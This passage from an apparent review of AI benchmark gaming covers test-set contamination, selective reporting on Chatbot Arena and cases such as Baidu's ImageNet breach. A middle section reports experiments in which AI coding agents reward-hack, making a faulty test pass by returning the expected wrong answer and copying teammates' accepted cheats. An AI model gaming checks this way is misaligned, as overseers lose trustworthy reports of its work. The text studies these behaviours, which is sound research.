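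In open training data, leaked questions are common for some older benchmarks, such as MMLU and ARC, and rare for many others. Nobody has comparable figures for closed models. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it is unfair to treat Olmo's data as unusually contaminated, because they could find the duplicates only because its developers made the data public. Criticizing only open developers would give others a reason to keep their data secret.

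Matching text alone can't show whether test questions were added on purpose. Half of ZebraLogic ended up in the training data of a team that was trying to keep test questions out, and adding them deliberately could have produced the same matches. Spiesberger and colleagues think the contamination they found was probably accidental.

Matches can't show that groups copied gaming from one another either. A group that adopts a rival's dataset is copying a training recipe, and may pick up test questions without noticing. Contamination becomes part of a norm only if groups know about it and tolerate it because others do. Gaperon's developers come close to this. They left their own data uncleaned partly because they would be comparing their models with closed ones and with open ones whose makers had not decontaminated extensively. This is one team's account of its reasoning, which a search of training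 data could not have revealed.

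## Controlled experiments on contamination and copied cheating

Experimenters can settle questions that a search of training data can't, because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They have measured directly how gaming affects scores, but to study copied cheating, they have used stand-ins for research groups, mostly AI agents.

### Training on the test questions

Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated some of their Gaperon models to see how much it would help. They collected practice and test questions from more than 40 benchmarks, shuffled the answer options where that was easy, and added the material to the last stage of training. They named the resulting models Garlic. The closest comparison is with their Pepper models, which they had trained on practice questions but not test questions.

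The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the prompt included five solved examples. In each pair, the first number is for Pepper and the second for Garlic.

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 8 billion | 24 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.2 → 69.0 | 82.1 → 83.8 | 83.5 → 89.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.8 → 39.1 | 54.9 → 59.2 | 55.9 → 70.9 |
| HellaSwag | 51.8 → 53.5 | 72.7 → 74.5 | 75.6 → 88.3 |
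| MMLU | not reported | 52.0 → 64.9 | 52.2 → 79.8 |

The smallest model gained almost nothing, while the largest gained almost 28 points on MMLU. Larger models usually memorize more easily, which may explain the difference, but the three models had also received different amounts of training beforehand.

Godey and colleagues compared the largest model with four models of roughly similar size from other developers, using the average score on nine English and French tests. Training on the test questions and answers moved it from last place, almost 10 points behind the next model, to third, about 1 point behind the leader. It still got a fifth of the MMLU questions wrong after this training.

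Godey and colleagues varied the share of benchmark material in the 8-billion-parameter model's final training mix, up to 75 percent. The model needed 16 percent to match the average score of Alibaba's Qwen-2-7B, and further increases brought smaller and smaller gains. They suggest that the ordinary text in the mix kept the model from memorizing the tests completely, but they did not test this explanation. Above 75 percent, the model did little except memorize, and its scores collapsed if the wording of the prompt differed even slightly from the wording in training.

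Contamination may work better early in training, since Godey and colleagues cite research in which early contamination seems to have allowed complete memorization. But if each increase in contamination usually adds less to the score, a group has little reason to contaminate heavily, because moderate contamination would bring much of the benefit and be harder to detect.

The harm to the model's general quality was modest. A language model acting as judge rated how well the 8-billion-parameter models continued short stories. The model whose final training mix was half benchmark material scored about half a point lower on each of coherence, style and originality than the model without the added material, and nearly the same on grammar. It had also been trained on 400 billion more tokens of other data, so the benchmark material may not account for the whole loss.

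Contamination also raised scores on CareQA, a set of health-care questions that was not in the mix. Pepper scored 39 percent, and a Garlic model with only 8 percent benchmark material scored 55. On three other tests outside the mix, the same model stayed within 1 point of Pepper. Its gain on CareQA presumably came from medical facts or multiple-choice skill it learned from the benchmarks in the mix. Someone who checked this model on CareQA would have seen an improvement and no sign of cheating.

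### Training on similar questions

Developers can also raise scores a great deal without using the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that newer models' lead over older ones disappeared once every model got the same practice. To test whether practice could have created that lead, they took models from before November 2023 and trained copies of the larger ones on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 math problems. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' real leads. After further practice for both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

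This shows that practice alone can produce such a lead. It doesn't prove that the newer models' developers did the same thing, but if the newer models had been better in some more general way, their lead should have remained after equal practice.

Before equal practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models, which did no better than guessing. Qwen 1.5's developers had included instruction data in its training text, while Pythia's training data probably contained little. After equal practice, all three families scored about the same for a given amount of training computation. By Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' measure, equal practice removed more than four-fifths of the apparent progress in scores per unit of computation since November 2023.

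The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, so its results don't show how much of the later progress has the same cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five benchmarks besides the first two, and with 36 chat and instruction models.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a larger experiment at Apple, in which researchers chose most of the training text for its resemblance to benchmarks. They compared web documents with practice questions from ten benchmarks and kept the most similar tenth of the text. They trained more than 500 models on differently filtered data. Models trained on the benchmark-like text needed only 35 to 55 percent as much computation to match the scores of models trained on other carefully filtered text. Selecting text by its resemblance to the test questions worked no better than using the practice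 questions, so leaked answers do not explain the gain.

The improvement did not carry over to other tests. In a longer training run, the benchmark-targeted model averaged 66.5 percent on the ten target tests, against 64.8 for a model trained with the popular DCLM filter. On 39 other benchmarks, however, it averaged 44.2 percent, below the DCLM model's 46.3. Targeting a single test did more harm. A model from a smaller run aimed only at HellaSwag scored 29 percent on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, whereas one aimed at all ten tests scored 49.

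A group that cares about the ten tests has a strong incentive to select text this way, because a rival that refuses needs roughly twice as much computation to keep up.

### Seeing a teammate cheat

A group could have all these reasons to game a benchmark even if it knew nothing about its rivals. To test whether seeing others do it adds to these reasons, an experimenter has to control who sees it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments (the design and analysis were fixed in advance) that did this with AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

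Each agent was a language model that could read and write files and run tests. It received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report if they couldn't solve the problem as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

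Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file marked a program as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw a cheating program marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

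That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the example, because the cheats came from live teammates, and teams with a cheater may have been working on problems that invited cheating. Vaid avoided this in other experiments by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1, and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

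Luna's starting rate was high, at 44 percent, because agents in this experiment knew that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents who read a sentence saying so cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 who did not read it. Much of the cheating therefore came from a shared reward rather than from imitation.

### Permission and method

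An accepted cheat shows other agents how to pass the test and also suggests that the team tolerates cheating. Copying would reflect a norm only if it resulted from that apparent tolerance. To separate the two effects, Vaid showed agents identical code and varied the description of it in the file. Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Approval therefore affects copying, but most agents copied the cheat even after reading that it had led to a penalty.

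Removing the labels altogether made less difference, with 74 of 84 agents copying the cheat instead of 81. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the code, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 (34 percent) still cheated. That rate is far below those for accepted cheats but well above the 7 percent for agents working alone.

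A likely reason is that the rejected code still showed how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program could pass. Similarly, if outsiders publicly expose a research group for gaming and explain a technique that other groups didn't know, some groups could be discouraged from gaming while others learn the technique from the report.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better, provided they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 percent copied one that the system had accepted. In another experiment with unlabeled cheats, 2 of 80 agents cheated after two warnings, compared with 61 of 80 with no warning.

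Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem that contained no cheat to copy. Within a single conversation, the rate was 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent if the first agent had seen such a cheat and 32 percent if it had not, so most of the effect did not carry over.

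### Spread through a network

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the end. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest cheated 2 percent of the time.

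The 44 and 2 percent come from agents in the same networks, and Vaid did not randomly assign which agents would have cheating neighbors. Some agents also cheated without seeing a cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 percent did so after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. All 12 networks had a planted cheater, so they can't show how much cheating would have appeared without one. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

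The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes an informal check with a similar result. In 200 runs, the programming tool Claude Code never copied an approved cheat planted in a software project, but it never removed the cheat either.

Other experiments produced a different ranking. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, let agents that had learned to cheat in training share their code with other agents. The proportion of cheats copied ranged from zero to about 85 percent, depending on the model and the type of cheat. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, was among the most frequent copiers, while GPT-5.5 hardly copied at all. Copying is therefore common among AI agents but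 far from automatic, and a model that resists one kind of cheat may adopt another.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains of agents, so that later agents had no direct contact with the original cheater. Cheating generally became less common when there were many honest solutions to copy. On harder tasks, where fewer honest programs passed, cheating persisted in several chains. This resembles a field in which gaming persists most on benchmarks where models score poorly without it.

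### Evidence from people

Vaid expected agents to respond to approval because people do, and cites research on how rule-breaking spreads. One of the cited works, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (1990), by the psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, describes an experiment in which people returning to their cars in a parking garage found a flyer on the windshield. When the garage was already littered, 54 percent dropped the flyer if they had just seen someone litter, compared with 32 percent if they hadn't. In a clean garage, the figures were 6 and 14 percent.

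The difference in the clean garage is based on only a few people. Still, seeing someone litter encouraged others to do so only where littering already looked normal, a response that could produce a tipping point. Littering is a weak parallel to benchmark gaming, though, because it takes no skill and nobody in the garage was competing.

### How research groups differ

Neither the agents nor the people in the garage had a reputation at stake. A research group that outsiders catch gaming a benchmark may lose customers, collaborators or reviewers' trust, and it will still exist to bear the loss. The closest thing to this risk in Vaid's experiments was a line about another agent's penalty. This difference should make research groups more cautious, but they also have far more to gain, since a high score can bring money and publications, while Vaid's agents earned only a label.

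Vaid's agents could also copy methods more easily because they could read each other's code, whereas research groups usually see only each other's scores. An honest agent in these experiments always failed the test, but an honest research group usually just scores somewhat lower, so it has less reason to look for a trick.

The agents also had an explicit rule against cheating. Research groups have a rule against training on test questions, but most of the field accepts training on similar questions, so a group can adopt that practice without feeling that it is breaking a rule. Finally, the 256 agents in a network were copies of the same model. Their behavior is more like one person answering repeatedly than 256 groups choosing independently, and a field with more varied members could be harder to push into widespread cheating.

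A more direct experiment would use real teams in a machine-learning contest. The organizers could tell randomly chosen teams how many earlier entrants had trained on leaked test questions, then check whether those teams were more likely than the others to use a leaked file.

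## Documented cases of copying, exposure and sanction

Four documented cases show how research groups, rather than AI agents, behaved and what consequences they faced. In 2015, a team at Baidu exceeded the submission limit on ImageNet. In 2025, Meta privately tested dozens of models on a public leaderboard, and the Gaperon team explained why it had not cleaned its training data. In 2026, the makers of Soofi S, a German model, accidentally trained it on test questions. Four cases are too few to show how common gaming is, but in three of them insiders gave reasons for what they did, which re-testing models or searching training data can't reveal.

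### Thirty accounts at ImageNet

ImageNet's organizers scored models on their own server. A group could upload its model's labels for 100,000 test photographs at most twice a week, and received an error rate each time. The limit made it hard to tune a model to the test.

On May 19, 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that an unnamed group had evaded the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. Two weeks later, ImageNet (2015) identified the group as a team at Baidu. Between November 28, 2014 and May 13, 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 submissions over the whole period.

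The organizers explained that extra submissions let a team pick the luckiest of many similar models and use the test results to decide what to work on next. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Baidu reported an error rate of 4.58 percent in May, compared with Google's 4.8 percent in February, a difference of about 220 photographs. At these error rates, chance moves a score by about 0.07 points (one standard error). If Baidu had submitted 200 equally good models with independent luck, the best would have beaten their average by about 0.18 points, which is most of its lead over Google.

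Similar models tend to get lucky or unlucky on the same photographs, so the gain from picking the best model was probably smaller. The gain from using the test results to guide research is unknown, so it is unclear whether Baidu's model was really better than Google's. Ren Wu, the team's leader, pointed out that Baidu's model also held the best results on five other benchmarks, which suggests that it was a strong model either way.

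### Baidu's penalty and its explanation

The organizers noticed the violation on May 14. Eight days later, they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months. Chen reports in *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* that Baidu at first called the breach an "honest mistake". The company dismissed Wu in June, and in July the team withdrew the paper about its system, *Deep Image*, citing "a mistake related to ImageNet server submission".

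Wu denied cheating and told AIwire that the limit applied to each person, so the paper's five authors could have submitted about 260 times. This doesn't explain why five people used 30 accounts. Wu also conceded that the team had twice submitted more than ten times in a week, which exceeded even the five authors' combined limit.

Andrew Ng, who led research at Baidu, explained the breach in a memo to staff that survives as a repost on an internet forum. The memo's main finding matches the company's public statement almost word for word, so it is probably genuine. Ng wrote that some junior engineers had heard rumors that other organizations had multiple ImageNet accounts, and "thus felt it was okay" to have them too (Baidu, 2015).

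According to this testimony, the engineers were imitating a practice they had only heard about. The organizers published a comparison with the activity of all other accounts and accused no other group. Groups that can't see what their rivals do may game a benchmark because they wrongly believe others are already doing it.

The rumor was only one of the causes listed in the memo. The others were that the team specialized in computer systems rather than image recognition and did not understand the danger of tuning to a test set, that the rule was somewhat ambiguous, and that nobody with more experience had warned the engineers. Baidu also had an interest in describing the breach as the work of a few people.

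The case looks like an offense in a mostly honest field. The team gained a place at the top of the ranking, but after it was exposed it lost the result, the paper and its leader. There is no sign that the practice continued. *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015) treats the case as a symptom of machine learning's new commercial importance. Large internet companies had recently hired many of the field's leading researchers, and Google had paid a reported £400 million for the London start-up DeepMind. Rising rewards would make gaming more tempting, but one case can't show that they caused this breach.

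### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, ranks language models by popular vote. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. Developers have no fixed set of test questions to train on, because users keep writing new prompts, but they can still report their results selectively.

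Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of about 2 million contests on the Arena. From January to March 2025, they also sampled live contests to identify unreleased models. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which released Llama 4 in April, and 10 from Google. None came from academic laboratories. They found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. A developer could test many variants under made-up names and publish only the score of the one it preferred.

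Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and explained that they began the study after noticing the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than commercial rivals.

### What the best of 27 is worth

Suppose a developer tests several variants that are equally good. Their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will on average exceed the true score by

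m × σ,

where σ is the standard error of a single score and m depends on the number of variants. For normally distributed errors, m is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. If a variant meets evenly matched opponents and there are no ties, σ is roughly 347 divided by the square root of its number of votes. The table shows the expected gain in points from luck alone.

| Votes per variant | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
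|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real Arena by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the difference is not surprising. A developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

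A developer usually tests variants that really differ. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points and the Arena measures each with a standard error of 11. The best of 27 will then score about 46 points above the average variant. Roughly 35 of those points are real, and the other 11 are luck that new votes will remove after the release.

Those 35 points show only that Arena users prefer that variant. The developer has found a better model if users prefer it because it solves their problems better, but has tuned the model to the leaderboard if they prefer its tone or its longer answers. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,097 and 1,059 in a test, with nine other models in between. Both versions had looked like good candidates for release by Cohere's internal measures, so Arena scores could easily have determined which one the company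 published.

### The Arena's reply

The organizers disputed most of these findings in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Their strongest objection concerns the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings, and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Both come from simulations whose results depend on how much the simulated scores vary. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27.

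LMArena calls the simulated spread arbitrary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. The table shows 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable for luck alone. LMArena adds that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. But this assumes that whatever wins votes on the Arena also makes a model better elsewhere.

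Both sides are right about the two identical copies. LMArena points out that the margins of error overlap, so the Arena did not measure anything incorrectly. But a developer can still exploit such ordinary errors by waiting for a favorable one and reporting only that result.

The two sides also disagree about whether the Arena favored large companies. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy for a few preferred developers. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer may test as many variants as the Arena has capacity for. It says it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of deliberate favoritism, but even an equal right to test many variants mostly benefits companies that can afford to build them.

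Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data together received 30 percent. In Cohere's experiment, testing three variants instead of one raised the company's share of collected prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. LMArena objects that open models account for 40.9 percent of contests, not the 8.8 percent it attributes to the paper. The figures differ largely because the lower one covers only models whose developers publish their data and code as well as their weights.

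Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training versions of a model on different mixtures. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result is weak evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6 percent correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. But that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena prompts, so the experiment only suggests that such training would also improve a model's results on the Arena.

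### Rules after the exposure

Singh and colleagues asked the Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead announced that it would state that all developers may test multiple variants and would mark retired models more clearly. If a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

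The provisional label addresses luck but not the choice among variants that really differ. Some luck can also remain after 2,000 votes. If each of 27 equally good variants had 2,000 votes before the release, the top scorer's rating would start about 16 points too high through luck alone. If the Arena then pooled these votes with 2,000 new ones, about 8 of those points would remain. Only a score based entirely on the new votes would be free of this bias.

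Exposure therefore did not end private testing, and the organizers planned to make it an explicit right. Under such a rule, each developer's best strategy is to test many variants, because a company that enters only one gives up points that its rivals can gain. The case fits two signs of a gaming equilibrium especially well, since the practice benefits the developers who use it and continued after it was exposed.

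There is less evidence that developers copied private testing from one another. Singh and colleagues report that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. They doubt that one company could take first place twice in a week without several variants in reserve. The sequence resembles the race in Chen and colleagues' game model, where each developer answers a rival's lead with a slightly larger one. But the companies could have taken up private testing independently, because the Arena offered it.

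### Llama 4 and the cost to Meta

Singh and colleagues also observe that the Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard matched the public version. In the best-known example, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one people could download.

Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is an especially misleading form of selective reporting. If one variant scores 80 on mathematics and 60 on programming, and another scores 60 and 80, a developer can report 80 on both, although neither variant achieves this.

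LeCun was critical of Meta's AI operation in general and was leaving to start his own company. His account is still important evidence, because he held a senior position and the admission did not flatter a company where he had worked for more than a decade. He also gave a rare description of the penalty. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". The Arena's reply to Singh and colleagues, by contrast, mentions no penalty for any developer.

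However, a chief executive's anger is weak evidence about norms. Llama 4 had also disappointed critics at launch, so Zuckerberg may have objected to the model's poor performance, the misleading scores or the embarrassment of being found out. Only an objection to the scores would discourage a team with a better model from publishing misleading scores too.

### A decision not to decontaminate

Godey and colleagues on the Gaperon team themselves disclosed that they had left their training data uncleaned, partly because of how they expected to compare with rivals who had done little cleaning. They were unsure whether cleaning it was "in our best interest as a research team".

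This is the most direct testimony that a group decided how to treat contamination in response to what other groups did. It also departs from the team's own game model, in which a developer's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. The team's stated reason suggests that it might have cleaned its data if its rivals had cleaned theirs. If groups across a field reason this way, the field could have a tipping point.

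The testimony has limits. Godey and colleagues say they were unsure whether cleaning would hurt them. Cleaning trillions of words also takes effort, and a small team had already spent 15 months on the project. Finally, their paper argues that the field's incentives favor contamination, and their own decision serves as an example.

Godey and colleagues left a collection of books out of their training data to protect users from legal risk, although makers of some rival models, including EuroLLM, had trained on it. Their models did poorly on Lambada, a test of text continuation whose passages come from that collection. Godey and colleagues accepted this disadvantage, but they saw no comparable harm in doing what other groups did about contamination.

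Leaving the data uncleaned did not make the models competitive, and the team mentions no penalty in its paper. Godey and colleagues argue that whether the field rewards developers for contaminating their data matters more than whether they do it willingly. They also write that because training is so expensive, developers have little incentive, "from a public relations standpoint", to avoid the filters that favor exam questions.

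### Test questions in the data of Soofi S

Soofi S is an open model for German and English, built by a publicly funded German consortium. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of its roughly 27 trillion tokens of training text. One of the smallest sources, QA-base, included the test questions of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The team had meant to fill QA-base with paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, which would have been training on the test task, something most researchers accept.

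This mistake is easy to make because GPQA has no separate practice questions, and the website that hosts it labels its only set of questions "train". A program that collects everything with that label will collect the test.

QA-base made up about 0.05 percent of the second-stage training data, but that was still 3.3 billion tokens. This is about 130 million tokens per benchmark, so the team probably generated many versions of each question.

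On GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions, the model's score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 percent (64 to 86 correct answers). Droste and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the increase. In the first version of their report, they called the model's performance in graduate-level science "particularly strong" and attributed it mainly to the reasoning material in the second stage of training.

The team had some reason to trust the result. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, so they attributed differences between the two models to the training data. Soofi S led by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond. The training data probably did cause this lead, but not in the way the team thought. With its earlier score of 32.3, Soofi S would have trailed by 1.5 points.

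The error also affected the headline comparison with other models. The team had divided each of five groups of results, including GPQA-Diamond, by the best model's result, then combined them into a single index. If Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had the best GPQA-Diamond score, at 50.0 percent, the extra 11.1 points raised the index by about 4 points out of 100.

In July 2026, someone outside the team found the GPQA questions in the openly released data. The team withdrew the affected scores within about a week. Its revised report gives the cause of the error and lists four affected benchmarks.

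Another result in the original report could have raised questions about the model's training. Soofi S was slightly ahead of Nemotron on HumanEval and MBPP, two well-known programming tests, but 7 points behind on LBPP, a newer test designed with contamination in mind. Training on familiar benchmarks would produce this pattern, but so would a real weakness at the kind of problem LBPP contains.

### What Soofi's developers copied

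One of the Soofi project's technical leads said the team had followed the example of Nvidia's datasets when it paraphrased benchmark questions. This is better evidence of copying than the rumor at Baidu, because Nvidia had published the datasets and the Soofi team had studied them. About half of the text in Soofi S's first training stage came from web pages that Nvidia had filtered and rewritten.

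The practice that spread was basing new training questions on benchmark questions, not training on the test questions themselves. Droste and colleagues describe Nvidia's material as "benchmark-seeded synthetic data", meaning that Nvidia used benchmark questions as starting points for new ones. Their report names the data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training as a closer precedent for paraphrased practice questions. Neither description implies that Nvidia or Olmo's developers deliberately included test questions. The GPQA leak seems to have been the Soofi team's own error.

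The case shows how an accepted practice can spread by imitation and lead to unintended contamination. Groups can confuse practice questions with test questions only if they handle benchmark questions, and once many groups routinely collect and rewrite them, some will make that mistake. Punishing the mistake would not stop the paraphrasing, since other groups could keep doing it and check their sources more carefully.

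The case also shows one sign of a gaming equilibrium but not another. Training on benchmark-style questions spread from one group to another, as the imitation theory predicts. The contamination did not persist after exposure, because the team corrected it almost at once. If other groups now check their data for the same error, fewer test questions will leak into training data, but groups will train on the test task just as much.

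### Who was caught, and at what cost

The table compares the four cases.

| Group | Practice | How it became known | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Test-set reuse beyond the agreed limit | Organizers noticed the submissions to their server | 12-month exclusion requested, leader dismissed, paper withdrawn |
| Meta | Selective reporting | Outsiders sampled the Arena's contests, and a departing executive spoke | Public criticism and loss of the chief executive's confidence |
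| Gaperon | No decontamination | The team reported it | None reported |
| Soofi S | Accidental contamination | An outsider searched the open data | Scores withdrawn |

Baidu received the heaviest penalty, although it may have gained only a fraction of a point. Its team had used extra accounts to break a written rule. Meta may have gained far more from private testing, which the Arena allowed. The severity of the penalties seems to depend more on whether a group broke a rule than on how much it distorted the ranking.

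Comparing Baidu in 2015 with Meta in 2025 can't establish that sanctions weakened as gaming became more common, which the tipping-point model requires, because the two cases differ in too many other ways. Baidu broke a clear limit in a contest run by academics, while Meta used an option offered by a leaderboard that depends on companies for the models it ranks.

Most of the known consequences also came from inside the offending organizations. ImageNet's organizers could refuse to compare results, but only Baidu could dismiss Wu. Zuckerberg's reaction hurt the Llama team more than any measure the Arena announced. Outsiders can expose a group's gaming, but the group's employer or funder often decides whether anyone is punished. An employer that values honest results may punish gaming, while one that only wants to avoid embarrassment may just tell its staff to be more careful.

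### Does openness expose honest groups first?

Open groups are easier to catch, so a list of known offenders can give a false picture of who games benchmarks most. Suppose a field has 40 open groups, of which 4 have contaminated data, and 60 closed groups, of which 24 do. Outsiders detect half of the open cases but only 1 in 24 of the closed ones. They would then expose two open groups and one closed group, even though contamination is four times as common among the closed groups.

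The Gaperon and Soofi teams fit this pattern. Both published their data, and one disclosed a decision it could have kept private. A closed company that made the same mistake as the Soofi team might still be advertising the inflated score without knowing it was wrong. Criticism that falls mainly on open groups would also give them a reason to become secretive, as Spiesberger and colleagues warned about Olmo.

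But openness also made the Soofi team's error easy to correct. The outsider could point to the questions in the data, which avoided months of argument about suspicious scores, and the team could trace the cause. Such help benefits an honest group but not one that games on purpose, so openness is more attractive to honest groups. Readers could strengthen this difference by treating a promptly corrected error in public data more leniently than a suspicious score from a group that refuses to show its data.

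The Baidu and Meta cases show that secrecy does not protect a group if someone else holds the records. Baidu could not hide its submissions from ImageNet's server, and Meta had to show its variants to the public to collect votes. Benchmark operators can therefore detect test-set reuse and selective reporting by closed companies, and can expose them if they are willing to publish what they find. An operator may be less willing if it depends on a developer, for example for funding, as when OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. No outside operator keeps comparable records of a closed model's training data.

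## What developers disclose, and attempts to set reporting norms

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's training data, so they depend on what its developer reports. Counting these reports can show whether developers normally disclose contamination checks and test conditions, but not how many groups game benchmarks, since a developer that reports nothing may still have checked its data carefully.

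### Nine developers out of thirty

In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) counted how many developers gave the public useful information about overlap, the extent to which test questions appear in a model's training data. They took the flagship models of 30 developers and left out companies, such as Baidu, that had published no results on public language benchmarks. They searched papers, technical reports and company websites for words such as "contamination" and "overlap".

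A developer passed if it had released its training data, filtered out test questions beforehand, or published specific overlap figures for the tests it reported, with a clear account of its method. Nine passed. Four had released their data, and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis or described their filtering. Google failed because it gave too little detail about its method, and the other 20 had published no analysis.

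Before finishing the count, Zhang and colleagues contacted the developers that had not disclosed enough and got new information about three models. The paper's abstract lists these three in addition to the nine, but a later passage includes them in the nine, so perhaps only six developers had disclosed enough without prompting.

The standard for passing was also low, because models passed regardless of the quality of the analysis. GPT-4 passed, with OpenAI having reported no contamination in a set of Codeforces programming problems. Others later found that GPT-4 solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems they tried and none of the more recent ones. That drop is difficult to explain unless GPT-4 had seen the older problems in training, though ten problems are a small sample and the newer ones may have been harder.

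Zhang and colleagues asked developers to release their training data or publish overlap figures whenever they report results on a public test, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. Each developer could choose its own method. The team had also tried to get developers to use the same benchmarks and scripts, which would have made the figures comparable. Few developers other than Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

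### Counts since 2024

Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the same developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), an annual rating of how open AI companies are, still lists overlap reporting among the weak points. The five rated members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle. Wan suspects that large companies want to avoid a very low rating but have little reason to aim for a high one.

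*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) is the nearest thing to a recount. Two outside coders read 38 documents, including 12 system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. For each document, they recorded only what it disclosed about the first benchmark score in the main text. The table shows how many documents gave each piece of information in full, with the number that mentioned it at all in parentheses.

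| Information about the score | System cards (12) | Benchmark papers (19) | Third-party reports (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding against test questions in training data | 0 (0) | 2 (7) | 0 (1) |
| Test software, budget and number of attempts | 0 (12) | 4 (18) | 1 (5) |

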